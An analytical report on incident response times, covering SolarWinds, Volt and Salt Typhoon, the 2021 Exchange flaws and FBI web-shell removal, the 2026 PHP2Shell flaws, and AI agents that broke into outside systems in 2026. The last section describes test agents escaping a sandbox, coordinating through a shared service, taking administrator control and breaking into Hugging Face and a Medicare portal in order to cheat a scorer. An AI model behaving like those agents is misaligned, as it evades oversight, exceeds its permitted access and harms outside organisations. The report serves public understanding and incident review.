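In ProPublica's view, Microsoft had reason to be relieved that no public review took place. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had known for years about the weakness that let the intruders forge login credentials and had refused to address it. Brad Smith, the company's president, had told Congress in 2021 that the hackers exploited no vulnerability in a Microsoft product. The two claims conflict partly over whether a method counts as a vulnerability if the intruder must first steal a key. A public review could have examined that question and the Justice Department's discovery in May 2020, which became public only through Zetter's reporting.

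The board's third report, in 2024, examined a 2023 Chinese intrusion into the email accounts of senior federal officials and strongly criticised Microsoft's security. The board then began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies. In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, before the investigation was finished.

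### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two Chinese campaigns that came to light after SolarWinds had lasted longer. One was by a group Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, which broke into American communications, energy, transport and water companies. Microsoft and the US government exposed it in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war, because many of the networks held little worth spying on. China denies involvement.

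The group was hard to detect because it used little malware. It logged in with stolen accounts and used Windows' built-in administration tools, which left almost nothing for malware signatures to match. It also sent its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers in the United States, so its connections seemed to come from ordinary American addresses. The intruders were in the network of a municipal electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days before the FBI alerted the utility in late 2023.

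Salt Typhoon entered the networks of at least nine American telecoms companies. It took records of who had called whom, listened to some calls and reached the systems that companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed in October 2024 that they were investigating and named China in the same statement. A White House official said in December that the campaign had probably gone on for one to two years. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries dated related activity back to at least 2021. The estimated start of the campaign had moved back by a year or more, and the estimated start of the SolarWinds breach had also moved back.

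The federal government did better against Salt Typhoon in one respect. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, said in January 2025 that her staff had found the intruders on federal networks before anyone knew about the telecoms breaches. They thought at the time that it was a separate campaign, but their findings helped investigators identify servers the intruders had rented. The intruders still spent nine months of 2024 in one state's Army National Guard network. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of that year that they had cleared the intruders from their networks, but officials still could not say when every company would have done so.

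## Microsoft Exchange, early 2021

In April 2021 the FBI deleted intruders' files from hundreds of US servers running Microsoft Exchange, a program for email, calendars and address books. It had a court's permission but did not tell the owners first. Intruders had been breaking in since January through flaws that Microsoft patched on 2 March. In July the White House blamed hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security. Security companies noticed the intrusions within days, whereas the SolarWinds backdoor had gone unnoticed for months.

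### The flaws and the web shells

The flaws affected organisations that ran Exchange on their own servers, but not those whose email Microsoft hosted in its cloud. The Taiwanese security company DEVCORE found two of the four flaws. One let an outsider act as the server's administrator by sending a web request that the server treated as its own. The other let an administrator write a file anywhere on the machine. Together they let an attacker without a password run commands on any affected server that accepted encrypted web connections, as Exchange servers usually do so that staff can read their mail remotely. According to DEVCORE's *ProxyLogon* (2021), every version that Microsoft then fully supported was vulnerable by default. The flaws were errors in the program's logic, so the attack worked reliably and other hackers could easily reproduce it.

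Intruders used this access to plant web shells, scripts that let them control a server remotely even after it was patched. An intruder saves the script in a folder that the server publishes on the web, then opens the script's address, enters a password and sends commands. Web shells let intruders secure access to thousands of servers in a few days and decide later which ones were worth stealing from.

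### Two months of private reports

DEVCORE sent Microsoft a working attack on 5 January 2021. The security firm Volexity detected real attacks on 6 January and later found traces from 3 January. It told Microsoft on 2 February, after the Danish firm Dubex had already reported attacks on its own clients. *Detection and Response to Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Bromiley, DiGiamo et al., 2021) describes web shells that Mandiant saw at a client that January. The security company Trend Micro published an article about such web shells on 29 January, but blamed a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2020.

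As with SolarWinds, several companies each held part of the evidence. This time, though, Microsoft itself had reproduced the problem by 8 January and heard of attacks by the end of the month. It still scheduled the patch for 9 March, its regular monthly release day.

Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, noted that Microsoft had almost two months to release the patch or otherwise help customers protect themselves. But an early warning would have shown other hackers where to look before server owners had a patch to install. Keeping quiet stopped working on 26 and 27 February, when attackers who had been choosing their targets began scanning the whole internet and planting backdoors wherever they could. Microsoft brought the patch forward by a week, to 2 March.

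The attackers were using the same method that DEVCORE had sent to Microsoft, and Microsoft investigated how that had happened. A leak from Microsoft could explain the surge in late February, but not the first attacks if Volexity correctly dated them to 3 January, before DEVCORE sent its report.

### The rush after the patch

Microsoft (2021) described the attacks as "limited and targeted" when it released the patch, although the mass scanning had begun days earlier. It blamed a group it called Hafnium, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Three days later it reported that other groups were also attacking unpatched servers, and by 10 March ESET had counted at least ten groups.

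CISA issued an emergency directive the day after Microsoft released the patch, and the bulletin announcing it is timestamped 3:14 pm (CISA, 2021). The directive told federal civilian agencies to patch their Exchange servers or disconnect them, and to search them for signs of intruders. Private server owners received only advice, including a plea on 4 March from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, to install the patch.

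| Event | Date in 2021 | Time since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First known attacks | 3 January | 58 days before |
| DEVCORE reports the flaws to Microsoft | 5 January | 56 days before |
| Dubex reports attacks to Microsoft | 27 January | 34 days before |
| Volexity reports attacks to Microsoft | 2 February | 28 days before |
| Mass scanning begins | 26–27 February | 3 to 4 days before |
| Microsoft releases the patch and names Hafnium | 2 March | 0 |
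| CISA issues its emergency directive | 3 March | 1 day |
| FBI and CISA publish a joint advisory | 10 March | 8 days |
| Coordination group first meets | 16 March | 14 days |
| Judge authorises the FBI to remove web shells | 9 April | 38 days |
| Justice Department announces the removal | 13 April | 42 days |
| United States blames China's Ministry of State Security | 19 July | 139 days |

Private owners patched quickly compared with earlier cases. The figures below come from Microsoft and the security company RiskIQ, as reported by Security Affairs and The Record's *Microsoft*.

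| Date in 2021 | Servers still vulnerable | Share of the original total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nearly 400,000 | 100% |
| 9 March | Just over 100,000 | About 25% |
| 12 March | About 82,000 | About 21% |
| Mid-March | 69,500 | About 17% |
| About 23 March | About 30,000 | About 8% |

By comparison, none of the 80 NHS trusts that WannaCry affected had installed Microsoft's patch after 59 days. Some Exchange owners were late because Microsoft did not release updates for certain older versions until 11 March. Microsoft also published a tool that gave servers temporary protection, and those servers are counted as safe in the last figure.

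Nobody knows how many servers the intruders entered before the owners patched them. Krebs on Security reported on 5 March that at least 30,000 organisations in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide had backdoors, a total compiled from what internet and hosting companies could see on their own networks. The FBI later cited press reports of at least 60,000 victims worldwide. The lower figure seems more plausible, because hundreds of thousands would mean that intruders had entered at least half of all the exposed servers. *Exchange Scanning #5* (2021), by Shadowserver, a non-profit group that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, found web shells at 34,647 internet addresses in late March, including some on servers that owners had already patched.

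### The FBI removes the web shells

At the end of March, hundreds of web shells from one early hacking group remained on American servers. Each had its own file name and location, which made it hard to find, and an FBI agent told a federal court in Houston that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove theirs. The Hill's *FBI launches operation to remove malware from computers in US* identifies Peter Bray as the magistrate judge who approved the operation to remove the shells. He gave the FBI 14 days to carry it out.

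The FBI removed the web shells by using them as the intruders had. Its staff opened each one with the password, copied it as evidence, and sent a command through it that made the server delete only that file. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The government blacked out the exact number of web shells in the court papers it released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021).

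A magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only in their own district. Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the federal rules of criminal procedure, however, one judge can authorise remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged "protected computers" in five or more districts. That term covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and "damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so the agent could argue that planting a web shell was damage. He listed affected servers in eight districts, from Massachusetts to Idaho.

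The owners did not know about the operation in advance, according to Breaking Defense's *DOJ Reveals Secret FBI Op to Clean Exchange Servers* (2021). The FBI had asked to delay notice until 9 May at the latest, arguing that the intruders might otherwise alter the web shells before it could delete them. The Justice Department made the operation public four days after the judge approved it. The FBI then emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify the rest. Some owners probably never heard about the operation, or mistook the email for a scam.

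The Justice Department (2021) said that the operation had not patched any servers or searched for other malware that intruders might have installed. An unpatched server could therefore have been infected again the next day. Deleting the web shell also removed evidence of the break-in, so an owner who missed the FBI's message and searched later might wrongly conclude that the server was clean.

### Consent

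One objection to the operation is that the FBI changed private property without the owners' agreement. The FBI argued that a month of public warnings had failed to clear these servers, and that further warnings might have alerted the intruders. This argument is more convincing for owners the FBI could not identify than for those with published contact details, whom agents could have phoned. The FBI had reserved the right to tell individual victims early, so it evidently did not think every notification would ruin the operation.

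There is also a legal objection to the warrant, which expressly allowed the FBI to delete data. The part of the rule that the agent quoted allows officers to search computers and to "seize or copy" data, but does not mention deleting it. The application was sealed, so no owner could raise this objection before the FBI acted.

The warrant's limits address some of these concerns. It listed each web shell by its address and barred the FBI from copying other content or altering the servers in any other way. A warrant that let agents install Microsoft's patch would have protected the servers better, but a faulty installation could have cut off an organisation's email. Many owners might have agreed to the removal of the web shells if the FBI had asked them, but installing the patch without their consent would have been much harder to justify.

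### Later operations

An earlier operation had also used this rule. Newman (2021), in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, had sought a warrant for American computers infected with Emotet, a criminal network's malware. Foreign police had already gained access to some of the network's servers.

The US government has used the method several times since. In August 2023 the Justice Department (2023) applied to search infected computers across the country, apparently as part of the action against Qakbot, another criminal network, that it announced eight days later. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* concerns home and small-office routers infected with the KV Botnet malware, which Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic. The FBI removed the malware from hundreds of routers in December 2023, about seven months after Microsoft and the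 government had exposed Volt Typhoon. Between August 2024 and January 2025 the FBI deleted PlugX, spying malware that hackers linked to China had used for years, from more than 4,000 American computers.

Preparation takes most of the response time. Before sending a command, the FBI needs a list of infected machines, a way to control the malware on them, a test showing that the command is safe, and a warrant. The Exchange removal came only 42 days after the patch, partly because anyone with a web shell's password could send it commands.

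### Naming China

On 19 July 2021 the White House said with "a high degree of confidence" that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security had exploited the flaws, and allied governments joined the statement. China denied involvement. Microsoft had linked the attacks to China 139 days earlier, on the day of the patch. Government attribution took about two weeks longer than for SolarWinds, and this time no sanctions followed. In July 2025, at the request of the United States, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom US prosecutors accuse of taking part in the intrusions.

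### Faster than SolarWinds

Detection improved the most. Volexity noticed the attacks three days after the earliest traces it later found, whereas the Orion backdoor went unnoticed for more than eight months. The Exchange intruders had to send unusual requests to a server and leave files on it, which made them easier to notice than a backdoor inside a genuine update. But Microsoft took 34 days from Dubex's report to warn the public, while SolarWinds had told investors within two days.

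CISA issued its directive a day after Microsoft's announcement, about as quickly as it had for SolarWinds in December, but agencies could carry this one out far sooner. They had a patch to install and known signs of intrusion to look for, and this time even 90 days of logs went back far enough to cover the first known attacks. According to GAO, all 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA patched or disconnected their affected servers and did the initial searches, and none of the 24 major agencies declared a major incident. Some agencies were still removing the SolarWinds intruders in August 2021.

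The coordination group was slower, first meeting two weeks after the patch, whereas agencies had announced the SolarWinds group within four days. By its first meeting, owners had patched about four-fifths of the exposed servers. About ten companies joined as formal partners, and officials credited them with showing the government how far patching had progressed and where attackers were still active.

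## The PHP flaws of October 2026

Attackers had been breaking into Exchange servers for two months before Microsoft released its patch. In response to the PHP flaws, several governments took their websites offline on 21 October 2026, hours before the patch came out and at least two days before the first confirmed break-ins. PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages when visitors request them. According to figures in Hindustan Times, nearly 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, including every site built with WordPress. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider without a password run commands on a vulnerable server.

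### Two years from the first signs to a fix

The first signs of one of the flaws appeared in 2024, when a developer repairing a problem reported in an outside audit noticed a related weakness. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays developers to work on the language, had arranged the audit. Nobody could show how an attacker would use the weakness. According to the Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking existing software or creating new ways to crash a server. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed a lack of resources as well as the decision process. It had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and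 funding likely led to the recent PHP security*.

The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further ways to attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used that model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own security agent.

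Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that, according to Wiz's researchers, the flaws were decades old and proving them exploitable was at the edge of what people could practically do without AI. Wiz and OpenAI both sell AI tools, so they have an interest in that account. But Matt Suiche of the security start-up Tolmo, which did not find the flaws, said that his team built a working attack in under 24 hours and that this would once have taken several weeks. Daniel Card, a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, stressed that a person had decided where the model should look, building on an earlier bug. These accounts are compatible, since people had already found the weak spot and the models made it much quicker to show that an attacker could use it. The repair had stalled partly because no one had shown this, and it became the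 Foundation's top priority on the day Calif did.

AI tools have also added to the developers' workload. The security team had published 15 flaws since 1 July and had worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but people make the decisions and work on every patch.

### The leak and the patch

The developers kept the flaws secret for ten weeks while they prepared the fix. They planned to release it at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which summarises the Foundation's timeline. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate on forums and social media, along with false claims about their severity and the release time. The PHP project published a warning at 19:30 UTC and brought the release forward by a day. It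 did not release the fix at once because the distributors that package PHP for Linux needed time to prepare.

About half an hour after the warning, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped others develop attacks. The next morning Chainguard, a software security company that had received the patch in advance, released it more than six hours early. Attackers could then study the patch while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

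Press reports differ on the timing. Geo News (2026) puts the leak a day before the planned release, which is correct only for the revised release date. SeniorActu's *Failles PHP* reports that the patch appeared at about 3:40 pm in Paris, 20 minutes before the announced time. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) confirms that the project published the advisory on 21 October. The table uses the announced time of 14:00 UTC (10 am on the US east coast and 5 pm in Finland).

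| Event | Time (UTC) | Time from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Calif and OpenAI report the problem | 11 August | 71 days before |
| Amazon records an attempted attack | 17 October | 4 days before |
| The flaws' reference numbers leak | 20 October, about 15:00 | 23 h before |
| PHP project publishes its warning | 20 October, 19:30 | 18 h 30 min before |
| Chainguard releases the fix early | 21 October, 07:41 | 6 h 19 min before |
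| Finland starts to cut public access | 21 October, 09:45 | 4 h 15 min before |
| Dutch citizens' portal is offline | 21 October, by 11:30 | 2 h 30 min before |
| French prefecture sites go offline | 21 October, about midday | About 2 h before |
| PHP project releases the patch | 21 October, 14:00 | 0 |
| Dutch DigiD website is back | 21 October, by 18:43 | 4 h 43 min after |
| Attacks that led to confirmed break-ins begin | 23 October | 2 days after |
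| CISA lists the flaws as exploited | 26 October | 5 days after |

### Who took the sites offline

Cyber agencies passed on the project's warning within hours. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) lists the European Union, Germany, Japan, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands among those that issued warnings that evening or early the next morning. The NSA issued its own shortly before the patch came out. In fuller advice published the same day, the NSA (2026) told organisations to patch immediately or, if they could not, to take the system offline until they had dealt with the flaws. It said the risk required immediate patching across US government departments, but private owners were free to ignore the advice. Britain's NCSC gave similar advice.

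Finland has the best-documented shutdown. Valtori, the state's IT centre, began restricting traffic from the public internet at 12:45 pm local time, according to Helsinki Times' *Government websites shut down in Finland over critical security flaws*, but left the government's internal network running. The sites that went down that day included those of the National Land Survey, the National Archives and the Defence Forces. Valtori said it was acting as a precaution, not in response to a break-in, and its director-general would not list the affected services, Demokraatti's *Valtori* (2026) reported. Valtori started installing the patch that evening but warned that full restoration could take weeks because staff had to test each system after updating it. It had repaired the main systems that citizens use by the afternoon of 23 October, according to Lapin Kansa's *Valtori* (2026), about two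 days after the shutdown began.

In the Netherlands, the government agency Logius took offline the websites of DigiD, the national digital identity service, and MijnOverheid, the portal where citizens see their official records. People could still use DigiD to log in to other services, because only its own website was offline. MijnOverheid came back early in the evening and DigiD's website by 8:43 pm, according to Nieuws.nl's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk* (2026). The House of Representatives and the Dutch cyber security centre also took their sites offline. A day later, most municipal and provincial sites were back online, but the data protection authority's was not, as Hart van Nederland's *Veel websites weer online na beveiligingslek, maar nog niet allemaal* reports.

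The French shutdown began in the early afternoon. At the request of ANSSI, the national cyber security agency, the interior ministry put all its exposed sites into maintenance, including those of the prefectures, the state's local offices. The tax office, the weather service and the data protection authority also showed maintenance pages that day, though not all public bodies gave a reason. The ministry said that the flaw had been announced a few hours earlier, which suggests that it was reacting to the public notice and had no private warning. Many public sites were still down on 22 October. *Failles PHP* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that ANSSI considered the websites repaired by 30 October.

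Less is known about the other shutdowns. Belgium's foreign ministry took its own sites offline, although the country's cyber security centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. Denmark suspended services including a national platform for communication between schools and families, and council websites in Edinburgh, Bristol and Oxford were unavailable for a time, according to Helsinki Times' *AI-discovered security flaws trigger website shutdowns worldwide*. London's Metropolitan Police also took its site down. According to an opinion article in Mint, Canada, Britain and at least seven other countries took government websites offline.

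### Attacks and break-ins

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded the first attempted attack on 17 October, three days before the leaked reference numbers spread. Either someone outside the group preparing the fix had already learned of the flaw, or someone else had found it independently. The tools the attackers used that day do not seem to have been capable of exploiting it.

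Attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied once the patch was public. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands within an hour of it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). By the next day the total was in the millions. German, Dutch and Japanese officials nevertheless said on 22 October that they had seen no successful attempts. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's cyber security agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected.

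On 24 October a researcher at the AI company Perplexity saw attackers run commands on three of his decoy servers, according to Clubic's *PHP2Shell*, though he had set the servers up in a way that made attacks easier. CISA added both PHP flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October.

The security firm Dream then reported a more serious campaign that had begun on 23 October. The attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network, and found 240 that looked vulnerable. They broke into 24 of these and an internal management server, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. The victims were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and three of the servers belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found AI tools among the attackers' files. It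 saw signs of a Chinese connection but did not identify the group, so TechRadar's headline about "Chinese hackers" overstates the evidence.

Mass exploitation did not follow in the next few weeks. By mid-November there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed intrusions, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Card told ITPro that he had seen no intelligence of anything larger, but that nobody can see the whole internet and earlier break-ins may still come to light. Some experts now think the threat was overblown. Others had expected far worse in October, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who predicted "a mass of incidents".

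### Servers without the patch

Estimates of how many servers were exposed vary with what each company counted. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, found more than 22 million potentially vulnerable systems. VirusTotal, a malware analysis service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions the project no longer supports. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 2.6 million PHP hosts and estimated that 1.5 million of them, or 58 per cent, ran versions with no patch available. Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

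The regular patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later. The project also published emergency fixes for three older versions, and some Linux distributors supplied their own, so a server running an unsupported version could sometimes still be patched. But the project's fixes came as source code, so owners had to build PHP themselves. Many owners who have left a server untouched for years will not know that they need to.

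None of these figures shows how many servers stayed vulnerable after October. Some servers do not reveal their PHP version, and a distributor can fix the flaws without changing the version number that an outside scan detects. Clubic's *Panne massive*, published a month after the patch, says only that many servers had yet to be patched.

Devices are even harder to count. ANSSI warned on 30 October that the problem was "not solved", because routers, firewalls and other connected equipment can contain PHP without their owners knowing. Taking websites offline did not protect these devices, and the confirmed break-ins that Dream described were on firewalls.

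### What the shutdowns cost

Most of the known effects were inconveniences. infoNormandie's *Seine-Maritime : une faille de sécurité entraîne la mise hors ligne* describes how French prefectures had to publish decrees on social media or post them on noticeboards. The Dutch roads and waterways agency could not show its full traffic information until the evening. A Dutch charity that grants the last wishes of seriously ill people could not open its schedule at about 7 pm, even though its website was working again, according to Dagblad010's *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (2026).

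Some of the offline pages carried advice people needed. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site with its guidance on the flaws, and the Dutch cyber security centre's site was also offline. No government seems to have published an estimate of the total cost.

### Faster governments or an easier problem

Finland began its shutdown 14 hours and 15 minutes after the PHP project's warning, and much of that interval was night in Europe. CISA took somewhat longer, about a day, to issue each of its emergency directives over SolarWinds and Exchange. The larger difference is that Finland decided on the shutdown before any known break-in, whereas NHS Digital issued its WannaCry bulletin after the worm had struck.

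Governments owed that lead to the private researchers who found the flaws and the developers who had a fix nearly ready when the news leaked. Officials could therefore tell on the evening of 20 October that the danger would last until a fixed hour the next day, plus however long they took to install the patch. Nobody had to find an intruder or work out how an attack operated.

The governments also owned the sites. Valtori could cut public access to Finnish state services from one place, and the French interior ministry could do the same for its prefectures, whereas NHS Digital could only advise trusts. Finland repaired its main public systems in about two days, while the trusts that WannaCry hit had left Microsoft's patch uninstalled for almost two months. Part of the difference may be a real improvement, since officials were willing to interrupt services before they had proof of an attack.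 Central control and heavy publicity probably explain at least as much of it. Agencies could still only advise private owners.

The shutdowns probably prevented few break-ins. Attackers made millions of attempts on sites around the world, but officials monitoring the attempts saw none succeed in the first day, even on sites that had stayed online. Most Dutch government sites were back online before the first confirmed break-ins. But nobody could have known this on 21 October. Suiche's experience shows that a capable team could build a working attack within a day, so a government that kept its sites running would have been relying on no attacker being that quick.

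Precautions like these become harder to justify if such flaws appear often. On 19 November the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws, according to Network Security Magazine's *PHP Fixes 7 Critical Flaws*. ANSSI had ordered French ministries to install urgent patches, and parts of the tax, health insurance and justice ministry sites went into maintenance. The agency said urgent patching could explain the maintenance and that it knew of no attack under way. This time people could still log in to their tax and health insurance accounts.

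## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were training or testing broke into other organisations' systems. An agent is a program built on an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The companies did not intend the break-ins. Governments had a public warning of the PHP flaws before any confirmed break-in, but in the best-documented case of an agent breaking into a government's systems, officials found out almost three months later, and only because the company responsible told them.

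| Developer | Whose systems | First known entry | Public disclosure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, by the victim | 5 days |
| OpenAI | Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | 19 June | 23 September | 96 days |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Google | Three companies | May | September | 3 to 5 months |

The table covers only disclosed incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If they are right, most of the break-ins are still undetected, and the typical response time is much longer than these intervals suggest.

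### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards its public models have, to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

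The agents reached the internet on 8 July through a service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using login details that others had left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

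OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in the shared service. More than 50 agents joined this message board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an account of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such non-profit.

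OpenAI and METR describe the motive differently. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that the models were after the test's solutions, which they expected to find at Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found other ways to get the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method. METR's explanation is probably better because its researchers worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, whereas OpenAI wrote its account a day after connecting its agents to the attack. In both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat on a test and wanted Hugging Face's data only for that purpose. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent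 "wasn't trying to break things".

### Seven weeks of signals

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had been receiving signs of trouble since May.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees agents messaging each other and reaching the internet | About 26 May | About 46 days before |
| Monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 27 June | 14 days before |
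| OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the shared service | 5 July | 6 days before |
| OpenAI restarts its cyber tests | 7 July | 4 days before |
| Agents begin to break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity | 19 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 days |
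| OpenAI discloses its agents' role | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 25 July | 14 days |

The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service to communicate, and the person on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the service. This time staff found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests two days later, but the agents found another way out.

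OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. "Failed to act" is the more accurate description of June and July, because staff had seen the activity but treated it as a fault in a test and did not consider that the same agents might attack someone else.

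According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it on the company's servers. The attack may also have been slowing on its own. METR found that many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for a reason it could not establish, and that the number of messages had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. It is therefore unclear how much Hugging Face's response did to contain the attack.

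Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it published its notice on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July while investigating the separate alert from the day before. Its staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken the same details. Without the public notice, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect those files to the attack.

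OpenAI's systems took longer to secure than Hugging Face's. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents were still gaining control of more of OpenAI's research network. The company began to shut the test down that night, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. The search took nine days, although the models were all on OpenAI's computers and the company knew what it was looking for.

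In describing its initial response, OpenAI mentions Hugging Face, the maker of the shared service, outside lawyers, CrowdStrike and the two research groups, but no government agency. Officials could therefore have learned of the agents' role as late as 21 July, when OpenAI made it public.

### The limits of the outside review

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review did not cover the earlier incidents, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network or the company's investigation.

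METR could establish what the agents did during the attack, but it did not examine why OpenAI let the tests continue in June or why the company noticed nothing between 13 and 19 July. The public account of both comes from OpenAI itself.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR said the report disclosed any removals important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. The US government no longer had a working Cyber Safety Review Board that could have done the review instead.

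### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to obtain unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The government released these records on 23 November after a request by Senator Fatima Payman. The table uses Australian Eastern time; in US time, the break-in happened on 18 June.

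| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June, 4 to 5 am | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2:42 am | 83 days |
| Staff first see the email | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 84 days |
| Staff confirm the flaw, tell the signals agency and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 days |
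| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 days |
| Prime minister tells the public | 23 September | 96 days |

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs and reported it 29 days later. The agency took the portal offline five and a half days after receiving OpenAI's email. OpenAI was responsible for about 94 per cent of the delay.

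The agency's handling was still slow in places. OpenAI had written to a public address for reporting security flaws, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before staff began to test whether the flaw was real. They rated the incident "low" in impact, which probably explains why news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute.

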